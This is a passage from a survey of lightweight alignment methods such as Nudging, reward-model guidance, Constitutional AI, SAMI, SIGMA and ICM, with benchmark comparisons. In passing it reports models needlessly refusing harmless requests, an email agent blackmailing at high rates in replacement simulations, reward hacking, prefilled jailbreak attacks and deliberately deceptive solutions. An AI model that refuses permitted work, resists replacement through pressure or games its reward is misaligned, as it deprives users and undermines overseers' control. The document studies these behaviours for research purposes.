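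| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The small model usually supplied only about 10% of the tokens. With stored activations, Nudging added about 15% to the running time for the largest Llama pair. On a smaller sample of the same benchmarks, Nudging beat proxy-tuning by 5 to 10 points. It can also combine models from different families, because they exchange words rather than logits. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model as the guide, the Gemma base model solved 65.3% of GSM8K problems, against 48.5% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

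Bare base models are a weak baseline, because a prompt alone can improve them a great deal. The URIAL prompt raised the Gemma model's average from 12.4% to 59.8%, achieving most of the gain that Nudging did. It raised Llama's average to 47.6% but lowered OLMo's to 16.2%, partly because it made OLMo refuse harmless questions. On open-ended instructions, URIAL scored slightly higher than Nudging with Llama and Gemma, and slightly lower with OLMo. An aligned helper therefore seems most useful for tasks with a right answer, or when a fixed prompt works poorly with the model.

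Nudging can't help where the base model is confidently wrong. *AlignBeam* (2026) reports that both Nudging and RAIN, the search method based on self-evaluation, fail on models that have lost their safety behaviour through fine-tuning for a specialist domain. If such a model gives a harmful next word a high enough probability, Nudging never calls on the aligned model. Fei and colleagues also leave open how well Nudging handles instructions with several parts, and how well it works on newer models with specialised mathematics and coding training.

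### Guidance from a reward model

A reward model can also guide a frozen model directly. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ complete answers and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. Soft best-of-n instead draws one of the $n$ answers at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) explains that this approaches the RLHF optimum as $n$ grows. The paper's method saves time by having a small model draft several versions of each reasoning step. Each draft's score combines its reward with its probability under the large model, which can compute that probability faster than it could write a draft. The large model writes the step itself only if the chosen draft scores too low. The method cut the delay by up to 28% on mathematics and science questions.

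Developers can also prepare a model for this kind of selection. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the reward during RLHF to suit later best-of-n sampling, which raised win rates by 3% to 8% over standard training methods. The method retrains the weights, so it complements RLHF rather than replacing it.

Best-of-n judges an answer only when it is complete. To steer earlier, a sampler has to estimate what each possible continuation will lead to. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, give the exact rule for a continuation $s$:

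$$P(s \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

The average is over all the ways the starting model might complete the answer after $s$. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and one opening leads to a reward of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another always leads to 1. Both openings have an average reward of 1, but the averages in the formula are 4.19 and 2.72, so the riskier opening gets more weight. ETS estimates the average from a few trial completions, which a smaller model can write. With a single step and a very small $\beta$, the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n.

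Scoring unfinished answers with the reward model takes less computation. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) divides an answer into equal-length blocks, samples several versions of each block and keeps the best. It samples more versions of the earlier blocks, for instance six, three, two and one for four successive blocks. With the same amount of computation as best-of-30, this raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B over its own unguided answers from 68.7% to 78.0% on a set of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Sampling more versions of later blocks did worse than sampling the same number for every block, which fits the finding that base and aligned models differ most at the start of an answer.

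Gradient guidance uses the reward model to propose new words, whereas search can only choose among texts the model generates. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that waits until the model is uncertain about the next token. It then calculates the gradient of the reward, which estimates how much the reward would change if a different token stood at that position. The method inserts the most promising token and lets the model continue to the next uncertain point. It repeats this a few times and keeps the version with the highest reward.

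Lin and Zhang compared the approaches on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The attacks in the table start the model's response with the beginning of a compliant answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored helpfulness, and the reasoning test is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A dash marks a time Lin and Zhang did not report.

| Method | Attacks that succeed (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Helpfulness | Reasoning (%) | Minutes per 100 reasoning questions |
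|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.0 | 6.0 | 8.03 | 44.1 | – |
| Token search (ARGS) | 43.1 | 4.0 | 8.12 | 51.4 | 1,455 |
| Block search (CARDS) | 35.6 | 4.4 | 8.41 | 50.3 | 528 |
| Best of 64 | 34.3 | 0.4 | 8.67 | 52.5 | 1,293 |
| Gradient guidance | 26.2 | 3.6 | 8.75 | 54.0 | 367 |

Gradient guidance did clearly better against attacks, but its lead over best-of-64 in helpfulness was tiny, and the two methods scored the same with a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model. It was slower than best-of-64 on short conversational answers. The starting models had already been trained on labelled data, so these figures show how much a reward model can add to an assistant, not whether it can turn a base model into one.

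### Too much optimization

All these methods rely on the reward model, which sometimes scores answers wrongly. When Lin and Zhang increased the number of samples in best-of-n from 2 to 48 on MMLU-Pro, the reward of the chosen answers kept rising, but their accuracy rose and then fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimization.

Suppose one answer in 100 is bad but has some feature, such as fluent false reasoning, that earns it a higher reward than any good answer. Four samples include such an answer 4% of the time, 64 samples include one 47% of the time, and 500 samples almost always do. Best-of-n selects it whenever it appears. Drawing more samples therefore finds more good answers up to a point, after which it mainly finds the reward model's errors.

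Best-of-n has no KL term to limit this, so the main protection is keeping $n$ modest. Soft best-of-n helps by sometimes passing over the top-scoring candidate. In Lin and Zhang's test, gradient guidance kept getting more accurate up to eight rounds of revision per segment, perhaps because it compares only a few candidates at a time. They didn't test whether its accuracy would eventually decline too.

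### A separate model that corrects answers

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) puts the borrowed alignment into a separate model that reads a question and another model's answer, then writes an improved answer. Ji and colleagues collected open models' answers to 27,000 questions and had GPT-4, a Llama 2 chat model and human annotators revise them. The correction model first learns to copy answers and then to revise them, so that it leaves good ones mostly alone. Ji and colleagues tried it on 11 other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, without retraining it. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the abstract reports an average helpfulness improvement of 68.9%, based on tests of empathy and of reasoning about dialogues. The results section reports 21.9%, the average on two sets of safety questions. Harmlessness improved by 23.8%. On one of the safety sets, the corrections made the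 answers of two Llama 2 chat models less helpful, by 5.7% and 6.6%. All 11 models already had some fine-tuning, so Ji and colleagues didn't test the method on a raw base model.

### Adding weight differences

The same subtraction works on weights. One can subtract a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and add the difference to a related base model, such as one with further pre-training in another language. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the aligned one and 0.47 in the related one, the new value is 0.47 + 0.03 = 0.50. The merged model runs at normal speed, but the two networks must have the same architecture and similar weights, so this method can't transfer alignment from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one. Adding weights also doesn't reliably add behaviours, because each layer's effect depends on the others. A related experiment in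 *Beyond Learning* (2026) copied selected components between the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. With medium and long answers, copying from the tuned model to the base model mostly worked best, but copying more components didn't always help more.

### How light are these methods?

None of these methods needs new labels from someone who reuses existing models, although the makers of Aligner did collect new revisions. They differ more in the other three respects:

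| Method | Weights change? | Extra computation per answer | Access and matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated fine-tuning, proxy-tuning | No | Two small models at every token | Logits; a shared vocabulary or conversion to bytes |
| Nudging | No | A small model at uncertain points | The base model's top probability; no matching |
| Best-of-n | No | Many complete answers, each with a score | Text |
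| Token or block search | No | Many partial answers, each with a score | Ability to continue a partial answer |
| Gradient guidance | No | Several drafts, plus gradients | Next-token probabilities and the reward model's weights; simplest with a shared vocabulary |
| Aligner | Not in the model it corrects | A second full answer | Text |
| Adding weight differences | Yes | None | All weights; the same architecture |

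These methods sometimes need less access to a model than they appear to. Liu and colleagues adapted GPT-3.5 to questions about recent events even though OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens at each step.

For a team with a new base model and an older assistant, Nudging is the easiest of these methods to try, and adding weight differences takes the least compute to run if the architectures match. The dependence on old labels matters most when a team wants behaviour that no existing model has. These methods can't transfer a policy the aligned model never learned, and a reward model can't reliably score qualities its annotators never judged.

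## Can a model be trained on labels it produces itself?

Guidance from an aligned model reuses labels that people made earlier. A developer can instead have a model judge or answer its own training questions, then train it on the results. Like training on human labels, this changes the model's weights, but people add few or no labels. They usually still supply written principles.

### Constitutional AI

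*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced human judgements about harm with 16 short written principles, called a constitution. The work began with a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful but not to avoid harm.

In the first stage, this model answers a prompt meant to draw out harmful content, criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. In one example, someone asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. It then criticises its answer because hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and writes a new one advising against it. Bai and colleagues collected four successive revisions per prompt and fine-tuned a base model on them, together with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

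In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A base model reads both answers and a question such as which one is less harmful, and its probabilities for "A" and "B" become the preference label. These graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. The remaining steps are the same as in RLHF. The team fitted a reward model to 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

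Crowd workers found the finished assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Bai and colleagues had told the workers to prefer an answer that explains its objection over an equally harmless one that dodges the question, while the older human labels came from a time when workers rewarded evasion. But principles also have an advantage here, since developers can rewrite them to change which answers are rewarded, whereas with human labels they would have to collect new ones.

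The model's critiques mattered less than you would expect from the method's design. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models revised their answers almost as well without writing a critique first.

### Starting from a base model

Constitutional AI still needed both human labels for helpfulness and a model already trained with RLHF. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used neither in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They started from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model, which LIMA also used, and wrote fewer than 300 lines of text: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples.

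The base model uses the seed prompts to write new questions, then answers each one using the principles and examples in its prompt. Every example contains a short passage of "internal thoughts" in which the assistant decides which principles apply. For a question about who is US president in 2025, the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and cites the rules on candour and dated knowledge. Sun and colleagues then fine-tune the base model on the questions and final answers, leaving out the principles, examples and thoughts. Like context distillation, this stores the effect of a prompt in the weights.

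The fine-tuned model did better on alignment tests than the base model with the full prompt, but its answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited encyclopedia passages without addressing the question. Sun and colleagues tried to fix this with another round of distillation, from a copy prompted to write at length. They report that the finished model, Dromedary, outperformed OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on several benchmarks. No aligned model wrote any of the training answers, although the team took ideas for the principles from Constitutional AI and Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

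A model can also produce preference labels without being asked which answer is better. In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues explain that DLMA labels and scores pairs of answers by comparing their probabilities under two contrasting prompts. They report better results than RLAIF on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and conclude that DLMA can surpass RLHF.

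### SAMI: making principles matter more

DLMA relies on a model's answers already depending a little on the principles in its prompt. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information: Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAMI, a method that trains a model to strengthen this dependence. SAMI increases the mutual information between principles and answers, which measures how much an answer reveals about the principles behind it.

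An instruction-tuned model first writes principles and their opposites, which the software combines into short constitutions. For each question $x$, the model in training writes one answer under each constitution. The software then computes how probable every answer is under every constitution. For constitution $c_j$ and the answer $y_j$ written under it, training increases

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\text{avg}_k\; \pi(y_k \mid x, c_j)} + \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\text{avg}_k\; \pi(y_j \mid x, c_k)}\right)$$

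The first term compares the answer with the answers written under other constitutions. The second compares the answer's probability under its own constitution with its average probability under all of them. Suppose there are two constitutions, one for harmless answers and one for the opposite, and a refusal has probability 0.04 under the first and 0.01 under the second. The ratio in the second term is 0.04 divided by the average of 0.025, which is 1.6. If training lowers the refusal's probability under the second constitution to 0.001, the ratio rises to 1.95, close to its maximum of 2.

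SAMI trains a model to follow whatever principles it receives. Its objective does not favor one constitution over another, so someone still has to put the desired principles in the prompt. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also help a model follow harmful principles.

A Mistral-7B base model was trained in three rounds. Each round restarted from the original weights and used answers written by the previous round's model. The last round took only 768 examples and six weight updates. With helpful and harmless principles in the prompt, GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the base model on 66% of helpfulness questions and 77% of harmlessness questions. Against Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the figures were 54% and 57%. Each set had 250 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so 54% is hard to distinguish from a tie. In one sample, the trained model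 declines to explain lock-picking because it is "illegal in most jurisdictions", which is doubtful. Some of the gain in harmlessness may therefore come from needless refusals.

The trained Mistral-7B won only 44% to 47% of summarising comparisons with the instruction-tuned model. The larger Mixtral base model won 65% after training on principles that the small instruction-tuned Mistral had written, which suggests that a weak model can write adequate principles for a stronger one. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also improved at following five summarising principles it had not been trained on. It beat its base version 67% of the time when it could reason before answering.

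### A model that writes its own tasks

In *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), the model does more of the work. People supply a short list of topics and risks, and a document describing the wanted behaviour, adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 model writes pairs of dilemmas that differ in one important fact, such as whether someone has given permission, and a checklist for grading the answers to each dilemma. It also checks the tasks, answers them, grades the answers and trains on the best ones.

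Training used only single questions and answers, but the model also behaved better as an agent. In simulations where an email agent faces replacement, the rate of blackmail and similar misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. A score for carrying out harmful requests with tools fell from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100. Accuracy on two knowledge and reasoning tests dropped by two to three points. A simpler method, which trains the model on answers it wrote with the document in its prompt, cut the misconduct rate to 11.6%, so the document and the model's reasoning about it probably account for much of the gain.

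Rewarding only agreement with the document made the model slightly more willing to carry out harmful requests, with a score of 26.7. Zhang and colleagues got broad improvement only by combining this reward with the checklists. Their starting model had already been through post-training, so the experiment shows that a finished assistant can improve itself but doesn't test whether a base model can.

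### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method in which a base model labels a whole dataset so that the labels fit together. The model labels claims such as "Response A is more helpful than Response B" as true or false. People supply the claims and a simple rule about which labels contradict each other, but no principles or example answers.

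The method looks for labels that the model can infer from one another. For a dataset $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the mutual predictability is

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \text{ without item } i\big)$$

To compute each term, the software puts all the other labelled claims in the prompt and reads the model's probability for the missing label. If the labels follow a concept the model has learned, such as correct arithmetic, the other claims make the concept clear and the missing label is easy to predict.

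Labelling every claim "true" also makes the labels predictable. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty $\mathcal{I}(D)$, the number of contradictions. Two different answers to one mathematics problem can't both be right, and if A is better than B, then B can't be better than A. The total score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\alpha$ starts at 50, and the team sometimes lowers it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

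### A four-item example

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do claims 3 and 4. The table adds invented probabilities to show how the score works. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

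| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | $50\,\mathcal{P}$ | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| All true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The third row scores low because it favours honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, so neither pair helps to predict the other. The first two rows each follow a single pattern, and the first is more predictable than its exact reverse only because the model already understands "harmless".

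The all-true labels score highest in this example because the penalty is small compared with 50 times the predictability. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so ICM repairs them directly. For a contradictory pair, it tries each consistent labelling and keeps the one with the highest score. Once ICM has done this for both pairs, the labels in the first row have the highest score.

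### How the search works

With thousands of claims, there are far too many possible sets of labels to check. ICM builds up one set gradually:

1. Choose about eight claims and label them at random.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one with a logical link to a claim that already has a label. The search can also return to a labelled claim and correct it.
3. Give the claim the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others, and repair any contradictions.
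4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls by $d$, keep the change with probability $\exp(-d/T)$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 21% chance at step 1,000. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. This resembles an optimisation method called simulated annealing.

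The eight random labels show the model what the task looks like. Without any starting labels, its accuracy was near chance, and when every claim started with a random label, the search usually got stuck on a poor set of labels. In a test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TruthfulQA, starting from entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, because later steps could correct them.

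### ICM compared with correct labels and crowd labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on ICM's labels and tested them on new claims. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a dash where the paper reports no figure.

| Task | Base model, no training | Correct labels | Crowd labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM |
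|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a word problem right? (GSM8K) | 48 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 60 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 50 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

Training on ICM's labels almost matches training on correct labels in the first two tasks. On Alpaca, it beats training on crowd labels by 2.5 points. This lead is modest, and the crowd labels were noisy because only one person labelled each training pair, while the test answers were the majority view of four people.

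ICM's mistakes do less harm than random ones. Prompts gave clearly worse results with correct labels that had been randomly flipped to match ICM's accuracy than with ICM's own labels. ICM's wrong labels are probably more consistent with how the model already interprets the task, so they disrupt its predictions less.

Another task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators got 60% of the test pairs right, while a model trained on ICM's labels got about 80%, almost the same as a model trained on the correct labels. Wen and colleagues chose this task to show that a base model can have an ability that human labellers lack, in which case training it on their labels would limit its performance.

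### An assistant without human preference labels

The team next used ICM to train a general assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. They had the model decide which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The pairs were too long to fit into one prompt, so this version of ICM starts from the model's own labels for the whole dataset. It then splits the data into parts and relabels each part with a copy of the model trained on the other parts.

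Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, up to 2.5 times as fast on chat.

A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus judged both assistants, so the result shows how well they satisfied that model. The paper reports no comparison by people. The amount of human labelling was also small by industry standards; Meta collected about 280 times as many comparisons for Llama 2.

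In a direct test of the Claude 4 Sonnet reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the ICM-trained model, which got 79% right. On difficult chat comparisons and a mathematics set, only the model trained on human labels did much better than chance, at 66%. The ICM-trained model beat one trained on just 512 human labels by 6%, so ICM looks most useful when human labels are scarce.

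### Simpler methods come close

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter. Putting randomly labelled examples in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the untrained model and prompts with correct labels. Bootstrapping, in which the model labels some examples and those labels go into the prompt for the next batch, did better. Combined with a rule against contradictions, it closed 83% to 100% of the gap, or 91% to 99% when the team used the labels for fine-tuning.

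These methods need much less computation than ICM, but they don't optimise mutual predictability directly. ICM has to recompute the model's probability for every labelled item whenever it evaluates a change, so its computation grows with the square of the dataset's size. ICM took hours on four processors to label 256 items with a 70-billion-parameter model, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

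Shrivastava and colleagues also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA test. Its consistency rule uses the correct labels, forcing answers to the same question to share a label if their correct labels match. For a question about the largest European city that isn't a seat of government, the rule gives London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same label because all four are wrong. If the model labels one of them correctly, the others are then labelled correctly too. This weakens ICM's most impressive result, although Wen and colleagues had found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately without the rule.

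### Coherence as regularisation

Bootstrapping and ICM add no outside information, so it is not obvious why they improve accuracy. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain it through regularisation, the practice of penalising complicated solutions so that a model learns general patterns instead of memorising cases. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

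$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P\big(a_n \mid s_n,\; \text{the answers before it}\big)$$

where $a_n$ is the answer to question $s_n$. This is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers, and $-\chi$ is the number of bits needed to write them down with the model as the compressor. ICM's mutual predictability is a close relative that conditions each answer on all the others, including those that come after it.

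In their example, 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while the other 70% are divided equally among four combinations of other sauces. The best guess for burgers alone is mustard, at 35%, but the most probable pair of answers is mayonnaise for both. Optimising coherence picks this pair, which answering each question separately would miss.

Qiu and colleagues prove that coherence limits how misleading a small test can be. If people check a set of answers on $N$ randomly chosen questions, then with probability $1-\delta$ its accuracy on all the questions differs from its accuracy on the checked ones by at most

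$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 checked questions and $\delta = 0.05$, answers that take 100 bits to describe can differ by at most 32 percentage points. For answers that take 1,000 bits, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

The bound depends on checked answers, so coherence alone doesn't make labels true. Qiu and colleagues argue that pre-training supplies the missing supervision, because a base model has already learned from vast amounts of human text. They prove that a model closer to the true distribution of answers gives a better worst-case guarantee. They add that this doesn't make coherence the best regulariser in practice, and they offer only a conjecture about when optimising coherence alone should be enough.

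In one experiment, a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored GPT-5's solutions to difficult mathematics problems, some honest and some deliberately wrong but convincing. The small model assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored each solution separately. When the researchers measured how well related solutions fitted together, the honest ones scored higher. GPT-5 was instructed to write the deceptive solutions, so the method may not catch errors that arise naturally.

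### Coherent labels for the wrong concept

The theory also suggests that the method can fail by producing labels that fit together well but describe the wrong concept. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems in which the preferred poem always mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because the model doesn't judge poems by whether they mention the sun. Someone has to describe an unusual preference to the model or provide labels that reflect it.

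The correct concept can also be familiar to the model but less prominent than another one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to test this and two other difficulties. They tested bootstrapping and several methods that look for a direction in the activations separating true claims from false ones, but they did not run ICM itself.

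In one test, the model had to choose the correct solution to a word problem, and the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of the two, picked at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, all methods except one group of ensembles gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

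The second difficulty is unbalanced data. Someone who wants to detect malicious computer commands may have almost only safe examples. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one, where 50% is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, no method trained on it exceeded 75%. A method trained on labels for an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. But imbalance didn't always hurt. On word problems, two of the activation methods did as well or better when every training solution was wrong.

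The third difficulty is that some questions have no correct answer. The team mixed arithmetic word problems with political opinions and measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the word problems. Equal confidence on both kinds of question would give 50%. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, so the methods were about as confident on political opinions as on arithmetic. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same work, adds that bootstrapping ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct. This matters for projects such as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei), which uses ICM to draw moral judgements from base models.

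Combining several methods, or adding labels from an easier task, helped in some tests but not reliably. Failures are also hard to notice, because people mainly use these methods when they have no correct labels to check against.

### Does self-training get worse over time?

A model that trains on its own judgements can reinforce its mistakes. Shrivastava and colleagues found signs of this even before any training. When they ran the original ICM code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 items. On the blog posts, it rose to 65% and then fell to 60%. They used the same settings as the original experiments, and other researchers told them of similar problems.

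Increasing the training data from about 2,000 items to about 30,000 raised accuracy by about 10 points when the labels were correct. With self-made labels, accuracy mostly stayed the same, and in some runs it collapsed to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data. The collapse happened when the model kept producing new labels during training. Setting the labels before training and leaving them unchanged prevented the collapse, but the extra data still did not improve accuracy.

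Methods based on principles can also degrade a model. With too much reinforcement learning, Constitutional AI models became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of their answers to harmful prompts. Models trained with SAMI produce gibberish if training goes on too long, which is why Fränken and colleagues use so few updates.

A model can improve by reusing its own answers. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model answer 100 word problems over 40 rounds, each time with some of its earlier answers in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, with most of the gain in the first 20 rounds. In early trials, some runs had collapsed onto a narrow set of answers. Drawing half of the samples with the original prompt made this less common, much as the KL term in RLHF keeps a model close to its starting point.

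Stopping early would also help, since the runs' accuracy peaked at an average of 45.9%, around round 20. But knowing when to stop requires some correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues did not count the 75% that ICM briefly reached on Alpaca, because someone without labels could not have known to stop there.

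## How do results and costs compare with human-labelled training?

No experiment compares all the lightweight methods with labelled training, so the table below gives the closest comparison for each method. "Not compared" means the experiments covered so far tested the method only against an unaligned model, the same model without the method, or training without human labels.

| Method | Tested against | Measure | Gap to labelled training |
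|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL prompt | Developers' tuned versions | MT-Bench, 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 2.5 points behind |
| Retrieved examples | Llama 2 13B chat | Wins against text-davinci-003 | 78.4% against 84.1% |
| DRPO prompt search | Developers' tuned versions | just-eval-instruct, 1 to 5 | From 0.40 ahead to 0.19 behind; from level to 0.52 behind when both sides have DRPO prompts |
| Context distillation | The model with its prompt | Alignment questions, toxicity | Not compared |
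| RAIN | RLHF and RLAIF models from the same team | Harmless answers | About level |
| Critique and revision (Reflect) | The model's first answer | Violated principles | Not compared |
| Power sampling | GRPO training on mathematics | MATH500 | Not compared; 3.4 points behind GRPO |
| AlignEZ | A 3-billion-parameter RLHF model | Three reward models | Ahead |
| CAA and ITI | The base model | GPT-4's net wins | Not compared |
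| SDA | The model without the instruction | GPT-4.1's net wins | Not compared |
| Proxy-tuning | Llama 2 70B chat | Five tests | Closes 88% of the gap |
| Nudging | Large tuned models | 11 benchmarks | From 1.6 points ahead to 4.1 behind |
| Reward-model guidance | The unguided assistant | Attacks, helpfulness, reasoning | Not compared |
| Constitutional AI | RLHF with human labels for harm | Crowd workers' view of harmlessness | Ahead |
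| Dromedary | text-davinci-003, which has a different base model | Several benchmarks | Ahead on several |
| SAMI | Mistral-7B's tuned version | GPT-4's preferences | Wins 54% on helpfulness, 57% on harmlessness, 44% to 47% on summaries |
| ICM | An assistant trained on human labels | A production reward model | About level |

Six of the 17 rows have no comparison with human-labelled training. Where a lightweight method matches or beats it, the evidence is usually about harmlessness, comes from an older base model or relies on an automatic score. The rows use different scales, so the methods can't be ranked from them.

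Labelled training also varies in quality. Sinha and colleagues gave three small instruction-tuned models further preference training with six methods and scored them on MT-Bench, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. Llama 3.2 3B started at 6.33, and five of the methods left it between 6.23 and 6.62. The sixth, ORPO, which adds a preference penalty to the instruction-tuning loss, cut the score to 2.12. ORPO also lowered Qwen3 4B from 7.35 to 5.41 but barely changed SmolLM3. A lightweight method can therefore look much better or worse depending on the quality of the labelled training it is compared with. This matters most for RAIN, whose team trained its own RLHF model for the comparison.

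### The same test with a different judge

Two teams ran the URIAL prompt on the same two base models, with the same 800 ordinary instructions from just-eval-instruct, and disagreed on whether it beat the tuned versions. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. Averaged over the five qualities other than safety, URIAL scored higher than the tuned version, with 4.58 to 4.38 for Mistral-7B and 4.69 to 4.60 for Llama-2-70B. Singla and colleagues used the newer GPT-4 Turbo with the same scoring instructions, and URIAL scored lower, with 3.56 to 3.66 for Mistral-7B and 3.97 to 4.07 for Llama-2-70B.

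The next table shows URIAL's score minus the tuned model's score for each quality.

| Quality | Mistral-7B, Lin and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Singla and colleagues | Llama-2-70B, Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-70B, Singla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.21 | −0.36 | +0.22 | −0.11 |
| Clarity | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Factuality | +0.21 | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Depth | +0.29 | −0.27 | +0.02 | −0.48 |
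| Engagement | +0.27 | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Average | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

URIAL still scores higher on factuality and engagement in all four columns. For Llama-2-70B, the reversal comes almost entirely from the depth scores, and without those scores the two versions would be nearly tied under the newer judge.

The two evaluations differed in other ways besides the judge. Lin and colleagues gave the tuned models their developers' recommended system prompts, which they note may make a model more cautious, while Singla and colleagues used a basic prompt. The teams also compressed the 70-billion-parameter models with different methods. Lin and colleagues applied a repetition penalty to the base models, and Zhao and colleagues found that decoding settings matter a great deal for base models. If Singla and colleagues ran URIAL without the penalty, that could explain part of its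 lower score.

Both teams scored answers from the same version of GPT-4, gpt-4-0613, which gives a rough idea of how much the change of judge affected the scores. The model's average fell from 4.77 in the earlier paper to 4.24 in the later one. Its clarity score hardly changed, but depth fell by 1.00 and engagement by 1.08. The newer judge seems to be much stricter about these two qualities, which are partly matters of style.

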